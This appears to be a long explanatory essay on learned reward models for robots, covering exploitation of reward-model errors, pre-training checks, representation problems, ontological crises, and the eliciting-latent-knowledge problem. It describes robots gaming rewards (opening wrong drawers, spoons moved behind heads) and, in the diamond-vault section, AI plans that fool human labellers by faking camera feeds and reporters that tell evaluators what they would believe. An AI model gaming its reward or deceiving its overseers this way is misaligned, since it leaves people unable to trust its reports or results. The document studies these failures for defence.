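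Before training, the team predicted that wrong stacks would increase if a near-red decoy stood in the second position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the target stayed in the first position but the robot trained with both near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored the blue decoy so low that the first position was better on average. All three predictions were correct. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

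Luo and colleagues also trained a much simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which determine how the arm moves. Because the policy had little else to learn, training could push it towards whatever scored highest. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. The same decline appears in the last rows of the β table, where the peach scores highest.

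The formula leads to a check that a user can make before training:

1. Let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts.
2. Label each one a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score them all with the reward model.
4. Reject the model if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

The check's prediction was right in all nine studies where the team used it. The team made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for the main Robometer experiments on drawers, afterwards. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video if there is no simulator.

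Nine correct results are encouraging, but they come from only two tasks and from versions of two reward models. The user also has to know which attempts a failure can replace. In the drawer task it could replace any attempt, but in the cube task it could replace only correct stacks, which the team learned by examining how the initial policy chose a cube. Someone who applied the drawer rule to the cubes would have compared wrong stacks with the average of all attempts, which was lowered by attempts that stacked nothing.

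### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If a reward model fails the check, weaker optimisation only slows the damage. Wrong-object failures under Robometer increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images Robometer received. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, re-rendered the eight frames and scored those. If the arm had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut.

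The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes stayed at 0.61. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and changed the wrong-object failure rate by only 1.9 points, almost the same results as training on true completion. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

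Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help, and neither did a simpler rule that gave no reward if an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The initial policy had nudged another drawer by at least that much in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule cut successes to 25.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects and a clear list of the objects the instruction names. It also removes information that people may want the score to depend on. If the apricot robot knocks a glass off the table on its way to the plate, the new frames show the glass standing where it was. If the robot has to move a napkin to reach the plate, the frames may show the apricot resting inside the napkin.

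The user can also use labels to train a separate classifier to recognise success. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled drawer attempts, including some by policies that had already been optimised against a learned reward. Starting from the second initial policy, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 points with Robometer. It did not increase wrong-object failures.

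### Scores that rise without success

In some experiments, the robot collects more and more reward but never completes the task. This happened in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) with a simulated arm trained to assemble a nut, because the general vision-language model used to judge success, with a yes or no, often output "yes" too early.

Their remedy is to reword the model's instructions without changing the model itself. They take a few successful demonstrations and cut each into clips that start at the first frame and end at successively later ones. A person labels whether the task is complete by the end of each clip. A second model proposes a new wording, and the program keeps it if the first model's answers on the clips improve. In a task of picking up a can and placing it, the model classified 26.1% of the unfinished clips as complete with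 the original wording. With the best new wording, it made no errors on the unfinished clips but missed 31.2% of the finished ones.

This is usually a good trade. If a robot starts with 17% success and a β of 0.5, and the errors fall at random, the formula gives 36% success after training with the original error rates and 52% with the new ones. The gap widens under stronger optimisation. Success can't rise above 44% with the original wording, because rewarded failures remain more common than successes, but it approaches 100% with the new wording.

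A wording that always produced the answer "no" would avoid every false success but teach the robot nothing. Gumbsch and colleagues scored each wording by the share of unfinished clips it classified correctly plus one hundredth of the share of finished clips it classified correctly, so this wording would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that reached such a wording rarely recovered, so they ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result.

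When a real robot arm was trained to put a lid on a pot, the new wording led to a success rate about 20% higher than the original after roughly 100 attempts, similar to training on a hand-written success criterion. The team warns that a wording may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the scene looks different later. Also, every unfinished clip comes from an attempt that went on to succeed, so a perfect result on these clips does not show whether the wording can detect a lid placed on the wrong pot.

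In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on failures as well. At each step of a video, the model writes out what has changed before it estimates progress. With SOLE-R1 as their only source of reward, robots that began with random movements reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the rewards and 5 when Google's Gemini did.

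For each task, the researchers compared the progress the model reported with the robot's true success. If reported progress is high and true success is low, the robot is exploiting errors, which was the case in most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini. If both are low, the reward is too weak or noisy to learn from, as in most failures with SOLE-R1. After reviewing 100 attempts by hand, the researchers attributed 42% of GPT-5's failures, but only 9% of SOLE-R1's, to reports of success that the images contradicted, such as treating an object hidden by the gripper as lifted. SOLE-R1's most common error was missing a brief event, such as the release of a latch.

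SOLE-R1's training data included failures, which Schroeder and colleagues made by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations and playing parts of real videos backwards. A version trained only on expert videos, some partly reversed, gave high scores to positions that merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited this more often. Schroeder and colleagues say robots can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar situations. Their real-robot results come from a single run per task.

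### What a user can test

The most useful figure to have before training is the reward model's average score for each kind of failure, measured on recordings of the policy that the user is about to train. Recordings of other robots can't replace these, because the policy may often fail in ways that are rare in them, and the average score that a failure must exceed to be reinforced will be different.

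During training, the user needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the reward model, such as labels on a random sample of recent attempts. If the reward model's score rises while measured success stays flat, as in the nut task, training should stop. If both rise, as with the drawers, the user still has to count failures by kind, which takes many labels. With 100 labelled attempts before training and 100 after, a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25% is only about twice the standard error. With 400 of each, it is four times the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

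People can count a kind of failure only after someone has thought of it. Luo and colleagues looked for wrong drawers because they had already thought of that failure, and a label of "other failure" would have hidden the problem as effectively as the accuracy figure did. Labels from video also miss any failure that no camera view shows, so the wax apricot would pass all of these tests.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the initial policy makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 60% chance that the mistake will not appear in 512 attempts. Suppose the reward model scores that mistake 1 and everything else 0.5. By the reweighting formula, training with a β of 0.1 raises the mistake's frequency from 0.1% to 13%, and a β of 0.05 raises it to 96%.

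## Value functions on a representation the machine has learned

A reward model usually scores a frame in two steps. A large network called an encoder turns the frame into the code z_t, and a much smaller network, the head, turns z_t into a score. The encoder can learn from unlabelled video, which is easy to collect, so people's labels only have to train the head.

Suppose the head is a weighted sum and people have labelled 2,000 frames as success or failure. A weighted sum of all 150,528 numbers in a frame has enough weights to match almost any 2,000 labels, even ones chosen by coin toss, so a perfect match would not be evidence of a real pattern. If the code has 200 numbers, a weighted sum of them can match coin-toss labels on only about 400 frames, so one that matches all 2,000 human labels probably reflects a real pattern. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot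 Behavior* (2026) makes a related point about robots that learn while they work. They get so little feedback that they have to choose among rewards defined on a few features rather than on raw observations.

A code can also hold information that a single frame lacks. When the plate's rim hides where the apricot rests, the two scenes look identical, but an encoder that also takes in earlier frames might give them different codes.

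Some systems calculate the whole reward from codes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, train a network on successful demonstrations to predict how the code should change over a short stretch of video. The reward compares this prediction with the actual change:

reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

Direction is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, so it is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Size is the length of the shorter change divided by the length of the longer one. A robot gets 1 if its code changes exactly as predicted, 0.35 (0.5 − 0.15) if the code changes in the right direction but only half as far, and −0.3 if the robot stands still. Nobody has to label any failures. But the reward depends only on the codes, so setting down a peach gets the same reward as setting down an apricot if both change the code in the same way.

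### LeCun's cost modules

Yann LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent that chooses its actions by calculating costs on predicted codes. He writes s for the code. Slides from Temple University on the design define the first one as s[0] = Enc(x), the encoder's output for the sensor data x, so s is not the true state of the world. The agent plans in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a code.
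2. The actor, a module that chooses actions, proposes a sequence of them.
3. The world model predicts the code that will follow each action.
4. The cost modules assign a cost to each predicted code.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total cost.

Because the cost modules are differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in a predicted code would alter the cost, and so which way to adjust the actions. Planning this way is slow, so a policy network can later learn to produce the planned actions directly.

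Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two kinds of cost. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule. The critic is a trainable module that predicts future intrinsic cost. In reinforcement-learning terms, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic is the matching value function.

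A cost for collisions is fairly easy to hard-wire, because a force sensor can detect them. A cost for "no apricot on the plate" is much harder, because the designer would have to write it as a fixed function of a code that means nothing until the encoder has learned it. Hibbard noted this drawback in his own proposal. The critic can't make up for a missing intrinsic cost, because it learns only to predict the intrinsic costs that exist. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, as LeCun claims, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module.

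LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company has raised $1.03 billion, and its chief executive warns that it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

The technical core of the programme is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA hides part of an image or video and predicts the code of the hidden part instead of its pixels. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that this keeps the network from using capacity on irrelevant details. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that, compared with earlier JEPAs, its model raised success in control from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planned 32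 times faster. Better planning helps an agent minimise whatever cost it has, but the designer must still decide what that cost should be.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero that bears more directly on the code's meaning. It shows that in a version called LeJEPA, the code recovers the true variables behind the observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a normal distribution and the data cover the possibilities evenly. The researchers tested this on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they sampled the joint angles evenly, the code accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, the figure never exceeded 50%. A robot that has only practised putting apricots on plates would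 supply this less useful, goal-directed kind of data. A second preprint from the same group found current models brittle.

### Codes for movements

Robots increasingly learn codes for movements as well. Videos of people at work contain no robot commands for a robot to copy. In *EgoLAM*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn the change between two frames into an action code of 128 numbers. A policy learns to predict this code from video, and a decoder then learns from expert demonstrations to turn the code into a seven-number command. In simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 79.4% of the time, 28.7 percentage points more than policies that only imitated the expert's commands.

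A learned action code makes it harder to impose simple limits on motor commands. No single number in the code has to correspond to the speed of a joint, so an engineer must apply a speed limit to the decoder's output.

A value function on codes, whether of scenes or movements, can fail in four ways. Two features may always occur together in the labelled data. The code may leave out something people care about. People may not know which part of the code to use. Further training may change what the code means.

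### The open gripper

Suppose the apricot robot's code contains two useful numbers. The first, z₁, is 1 if an apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise. The second, z₂, is 1 if the gripper is open beside the plate and 0 otherwise. The head calculates

V = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

In every labelled success, the robot has just let go of an apricot, so both numbers and the label are 1. In every labelled failure, all three are 0. Any pair of weights that add up to 1 fits these labels perfectly. If the robot then opens its gripper beside an empty plate, the score is w₂, which can be anything from 0 to 1 even if we rule out negative weights.

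The training method determines which of these solutions the machine learns. Ordinary gradient descent, starting with both weights at 0, finds the smallest weights that fit, which are 0.5 and 0.5, so the empty plate scores 0.5. But if the encoder represents the open gripper as 3 instead of 1, the smallest weights are 0.1 for the apricot and 0.3 for the gripper, and the empty plate scores 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. The score depends on how strongly the encoder represents each feature, which is unrelated to what the labeller meant.

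One label can fix this example, since w₂ must be 0 if a person marks the open gripper beside the empty plate as a failure. But a real code has hundreds of numbers, and somebody has to collect a recording that separates each pair of features that coincide. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar confusion in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

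In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program compared pairs of attempts using the true reward, and a network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

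| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward (45.0 versus 3.4 in reaching), so poor training of the policies can't explain the gap.

The feeding task shows how this happens. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from in front. Suppose we measure the spoon's position in centimetres, with positive numbers in front of the mouth and negative numbers behind it. As the spoon approaches from in front, its position and its distance from the mouth both fall from 10 to 5 to 0, so a reward that rises as the position falls ranks these attempts correctly.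 But that reward is higher for a spoon 15 centimetres behind the mouth, at −15, than for a spoon in the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

Motor commands were another source of error. The scratching reward gave too much weight to the commands for two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward for that task doesn't depend on joint angles or speeds, and the policy performed better when the network received fewer of these measurements.

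These networks had an easier problem than a head on a learned code. Their inputs were named measurements, and in the main experiment they included everything needed to work out the true reward. But Tien and colleagues chose the three tasks because the problem occurs in them, so we can't tell from the results how common it is. The comparisons also came from a fixed set of attempts. If people kept labelling the robot's new behaviour, as they did for Hopper's backflips, they would soon see a spoon behind someone's head and rate that behaviour lower. Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and repeated requests for feedback.

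### What the code leaves out

The wax apricot was a problem earlier because it looked the same as a real one on video. Now suppose the camera shows a slight difference in colour, and the labeller notices it every time. If the encoder gives both apricots the same code, the head must still give them the same score, however many labels it is trained on.

Training can lead encoders to drop such details. Suppose a wax apricot differs from a real one by 10 levels of brightness at each of the 314 points it covers. A lamp that changes all 50,176 points in the frame by 10 levels produces a squared difference about 160 times as large. An encoder trained to reconstruct frames from a short code therefore reduces its error far more by recording the lamp than by recording the wax. A JEPA doesn't reconstruct pixels, but it may not keep the difference either. Wax and real apricots roll and come to rest in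 much the same way, so telling them apart hardly helps to predict the next code.

Ding and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in LAOM, an earlier method for learning action codes. A classifier that used LAOM's codes identified human actions correctly 70.6% of the time, but a network used to recover wrist movements from the same codes accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Even with thousands of clips labelled for how gently the robot turns the apricot, a head trained on these codes would have very little to learn from. EgoLAM reduces this loss by training the network to produce codes from which a small network can recover the wrist movements. This requires the designer to know in advance what the codes should keep and to have measurements of it.

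If the encoder discards information that the labels depend on, the head cannot fit every label. Suppose a labeller has correctly marked 90 real apricots as successes and 10 wax ones as failures, but all 100 frames have the same code. The head does best by giving every frame 0.9, and an engineer who looks at the mismatches may find the wax apricots. The engineer can then lengthen the code or let the labels train the encoder as well as the head, although a large encoder needs many more labels than a small head does. When features coincide in the labelled frames, the head fits every label, so there are no mismatches to reveal the problem.

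### Patterns without names

Even if one part of the learned representation indicates exactly whether an apricot is on the plate, the designer doesn't know which part. Byrnes raises this problem for brain-like AI systems. He expects their world models to consist of unlabelled patterns built from other patterns, and ultimately from sensor data. When a robot with such a world model watches somebody put an apricot on a plate, pattern 40,112 becomes active along with patterns 7,385 and 91,660. A programmer who wants to reward the robot when an apricot is on the plate has to know which of these patterns to use.

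Labels narrow the search by letting the programmer look for patterns that are active in recordings marked as successes and inactive in the rest. But several patterns may fit the labels, such as one for the apricot, one for the open gripper and one for what the labeller is about to say. Finding the right pattern in a world model is a separate research problem.

Byrnes considers getting around this by giving human input a special channel. For example, the program could automatically treat every keystroke on a certain keyboard as a deliberate human action, so it wouldn't have to find "deliberate human action" among its patterns. The program could then predict what a person will type, but Byrnes doesn't see how to get from that prediction to what the person wants without returning to the unlabelled patterns.

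### When the code changes

Suppose the designer has found the right pattern. In the current code, the first number shows whether an apricot is on the plate and the second shows whether the lamp is on, so the value function is the first number. The robot's encoder then trains on another month of video, and the two numbers swap places. The new code contains the same information and predicts equally well, but the old value function gives the robot the highest score for turning on the lamp.

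Even the conditions of the LeJEPA proof don't rule this out. The proof guarantees the true variables only up to a rotation, and a 90-degree rotation swaps two of them and flips the sign of one.

An engineer can handle this kind of change by storing the labelled frames as well as their codes. The new encoder then turns the frames into new codes, and the engineer retrains the head on the same labels. The remedy is less clear when the new model divides up the world differently. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to model the world. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its designers replace this model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer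 clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

A goal defined on sensor data avoids the crisis, because the format of the data stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since builders care about changes in the environment and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. He instead proposes translating the goal, a utility function U on the states of the old model, into the new model. He looks for a mapping φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

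To choose φ, he also looks for a mapping ψ in the other direction and requires that each model can stand in for the other. For example, if we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. A program adjusts φ and ψ to minimize the total disagreement, measured by KL divergence.

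He tested this on a corridor. An agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to be on the one at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best mapping from ten runs of the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second new square with the old second, and the fourth new square with the old third. It split the middle square about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, every other square gets 0, and the agent goes to the right-hand end, as we would expect.

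If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same φ would give a utility of 1 to the fourth new square and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is correct if the owner meant "one step from the right-hand end", but the owner may have meant "two steps from the left-hand end", which is now the middle square. We can't determine from the structure of the two models which one the owner meant.

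De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, it assumes that the sensors and motors stay the same, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models. The engineer who stored labelled frames would also eventually meet cases that the labels don't decide. For example, if the old code treated all apricots alike, the new code separates fresh from dried, and the labelled frames contain only fresh ones, the labels don't determine whether a dried apricot counts.

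### Comparing videos by similarity

One response to these problems is to train the representation itself to agree with people. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) use the term "representation misalignment" for a learned representation's failure to capture what people care about in a task. They argue that researchers should explicitly align a robot's representation as well as teach it the task, because people are the ultimate judges of its performance.

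*What Matters to You?* (2023) defines the alignment between a person's representation and a robot's by how well their similarity judgments agree, because nobody can observe a person's internal representation directly. The person watches three videos and says whether the first is more like the second or the third. The robot's judgment is whichever of those two has a code closer to the code of the first.

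Suppose the apricot robot's code consists of the room's brightness, from 0 to 10, and a number that is 1 if an apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise.

| Video | Code |
|---|---|
| A: daylight, apricot on the plate | (10, 1) |
| B: evening, apricot on the plate | (2, 1) |
| C: daylight, apricot beside the plate | (10, 0) |

A person who cares about the apricot will say that A is more like B than C. In the robot's code, A is 8 units from B and only 1 from C. If training divides the brightness by 10, A is 0.8 from B and still 1 from C, so A is now closer to B, which matches the person's judgment.

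Such training could reduce two of the four problems. A head relies more on features that the code represents strongly, so it helps if those are the features people attend to. If people say that real and wax apricots are different, training would push the encoder to preserve the difference. People would still have to compare videos that show the difference, and the numbers in the code would still have no names.

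*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) lists other ways for people to teach a robot features, such as selecting them from a list or building new ones step by step. It objects that these methods need either a hand-defined feature set or simple inputs such as positions, not camera images. Its own method uses people's preferences to adjust the robot's visual representation.

### Correcting features in words

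*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* instead gives the robot features that people can name. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a laptop, and a language model writes the code that calculates each one. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations. When a user types a correction, the system, FLEX, can add a missing feature, generalise one that is too narrow, or mask one that is irrelevant. If a robot is carrying coffee and the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the distance to the laptop, generalises it to all electronic devices, and masks a feature about a nearby bowl.

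The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in seven simple navigation scenarios, on a scale from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best possible. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in every scenario. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature set at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99. In simulations of an arm with seven joints, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it as the objects on the table changed.

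Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers had told them which behaviour to aim for, so the study doesn't show how well people can convey their own wishes. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which fails for unusual personal preferences. It can't use the word "further" in "stay even further away from the laptop", because it treats corrections as information about which features matter, not how much they matter.

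Named features remove the need to search for the right pattern, and they keep their meaning when an encoder changes. But computing a feature such as the distance to a laptop requires knowing the laptop's position. On a real robot, another network has to find the laptop in the camera's frames, and that network can lose information or confuse one object with another.

### Asking about the neglected feature

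People demonstrating a task tend to attend to some features and neglect others. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about the neglected features. An earlier method uses the demonstrations and a language model to sort the features into three groups: well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the weights of the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near 0. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which movement in each pair is better, choosing the pairs it expects to learn the most from. Because it is uncertain only about the neglected features, it chooses movements that differ in those features.

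The apricot robot could use such a question to separate its two coinciding features. One clip would show an apricot on the plate and a closed gripper, and the other an empty plate and an open gripper. If the person prefers the first, the apricot feature must have the larger weight.

In simulations, Merker and colleagues compared this with a standard method that chooses questions in the same way but treats everything it learned from the demonstrations as correct. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the new method earned 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

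The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, both this explanation and the better choice of questions significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. People found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, but they didn't significantly prefer having one, and one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The same problem appeared in simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the reward worse, because the robot can't learn from answers about one feature how to balance it against the others.

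The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which the robot would normally have to work out for itself. Each simulated task also had only four relevant features, all on the robot's list from the start. If the apricot robot's list has no feature that distinguishes wax from fruit, none of its questions will be about wax. A user who picks up the fruit could type a correction into FLEX, but the new feature would still need a sensor reading that differs between wax and fruit.

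## Describing the world or predicting the labeller

A robot may be able to detect that an apricot is made of wax even if everyone who watches the video thinks it is real. If the robot's world model correctly predicts that a kitchen scale will read 15 grams when somebody weighs the fruit, some part of the model must distinguish wax from apricot. People could then ask the robot about things the video doesn't show, but it is hard to train it to give the true answer rather than the answer a person would give after watching the video.

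Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem and many attempts to solve it. "Latent" here means hidden from the people who ask the question. (Paul Christiano was also the first author of the backflip study.)

### A diamond in a vault

Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and motors. It chooses its actions in four steps:

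1. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe.
3. Another network learns from these judgements to score predicted videos.
4. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest score.

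Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. The search can therefore select a plan in which the diamond disappears and the camera shows a fake one, much as the apricot robot could hold a photograph in front of its lens.

But the predictor has to predict the video accurately. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must represent internally that something has happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second network, the reporter, which answers ordinary-language questions using the predictor's internal state. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond in the vault?", people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

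The reporter has to learn from labels too. The obvious approach is to train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is easy to spot, and hope it also answers correctly in harder scenes.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and predicts what a person would conclude from them.

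| Scene | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it out in front of the camera | An empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes it and hangs a photograph over the lens, with one edge showing | A diamond and the edge of a photograph | no | no |
| A thief takes it and feeds a flawless fake recording to the camera | A diamond | no | yes |

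People can confidently label the first three scenes, so those can go into the training set. The two reporters give different answers only for the fourth. If training has produced the simulator, the search program again gets a high score for plans that fool people.

The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. People label each clip using only the video and the actions.
2. A reporter can therefore match every label by working out what a person would conclude from that video and those actions.
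3. If every label is correct and the predictor has inferred the truth in every clip, a reporter that translates the predictor's state also matches every label.
4. Labels can favour one reporter over another only in clips where the reporters' answers differ.
5. In some scenes outside the training set, a person would be fooled but the predictor would not.

The labels therefore can't determine which reporter the training produces, and the choice matters in the scenes where people most need a true answer. Training may still not produce the simulator, because networks and training methods favour some solutions over others even when all of them fit the data, as gradient descent did with the open gripper. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. The third premise also assumes that "diamond" or "apricot" has some counterpart in the predictor,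 which the next section examines.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. If the agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also true, so rewarding true answers in training does reward honesty there.

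Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside the training set. If the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. Unlike Lang and colleagues' theorem about labellers with partial views, which concerned what a robot learns to do, this result concerns what a machine learns to report and applies even when every training label is right.

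### Ten wrong labels

Some labels are usually wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 clips and are fooled in 10 of them. The translator gives the true answer for those 10 clips, so its answers don't match the labels there. The simulator gives the answer a fooled person would give, so it matches all 1,000 labels. The translator's 10 true answers are counted as errors in training, which moves the network away from them.

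Mistakes that can't be predicted from the recording do less damage, because they give the simulator no advantage. If a labeller presses the wrong key in 10 random clips, nothing in the video indicates which clips they are, and both reporters disagree with all 10 labels. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible score is a simulator.

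Christiano and colleagues cite Yudkowsky for an earlier version of this argument. The best predictor of when someone presses a button has to account for the person pressing it, including that person's mistakes. On this view, as an apricot robot got better at predicting button presses, it would learn more about the person watching the screen and less about apricots.

Training can still select the translator despite a few wrong labels if something else in training favours it. Suppose each reporter gives its answer a probability of 99%, and its penalty for each clip is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. A mismatch then adds about 4.6 more than a match, so 10 clips on which the labeller was fooled raise the translator's total penalty by about 46. If the training method also penalises some other property, and this penalty is 60 lower for the translator, the translator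 has the lower total penalty with up to 13 such clips but not with 14.

This is why Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the case with no errors. They want to find such an advantage for the translator first, and then ask how many errors it can outweigh. They also suggest ways to limit errors. The training could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, so that doubtful clips don't count against the translator. A second AI could point out how a labeller might be wrong. A program could look for the few clips with an unusually large influence on the reporter, and people could relabel those more carefully.

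This standard is demanding, though, and it gets stricter the more clips the reporter needs to learn from. If 10,000 clips are enough, people must be fooled by well under 1 in 10,000, but if it needs a billion, even one clip that fools them might be too many.

### Better-informed labellers

If the simulator copies what people believe, one remedy is to have people who know more supply the labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the vault's camera. The vault's operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9 to hide a theft. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. If the operator labels the clip, the label is correct, and a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

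A reporter could still match the operator's labels by simulating a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would fail only if the AI found a weakness no person could think of, perhaps one that depends on undiscovered physics.

AI assistants could help people learn that physics, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are trustworthy. But in the counterexample, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing than training one that can also explain to people why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computing than training the predictor alone. With so little extra computing, the predictor may learn things that no assistant has managed to teach anyone.

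Their third proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. This might close the gap in knowledge, but the best picture for prediction may contain nothing that people would recognise as a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the camera's output perfectly and still not know how to label the clip.

All three proposals reduce the number of scenes where the simulator gives a false answer. For a kitchen robot, the first may leave none that matter, because a person who plants wax apricots and labels the clips covers most of what a bolted-down arm could do. But the first proposal doesn't help with deceptions that nobody could have planted.

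### Penalties on the reporter

The other group of remedies penalises some internal feature of the reporter that the simulator should have and the translator should not. This does not involve finding clips on which the two reporters differ.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons about vaults, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. If the model of a person takes a million numbers to write down and the dictionary takes 100,000, the penalty favours the translator. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor does, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor represents the room atom by atom and the dictionary needs 10 million numbers, the same penalty favours the simulator.

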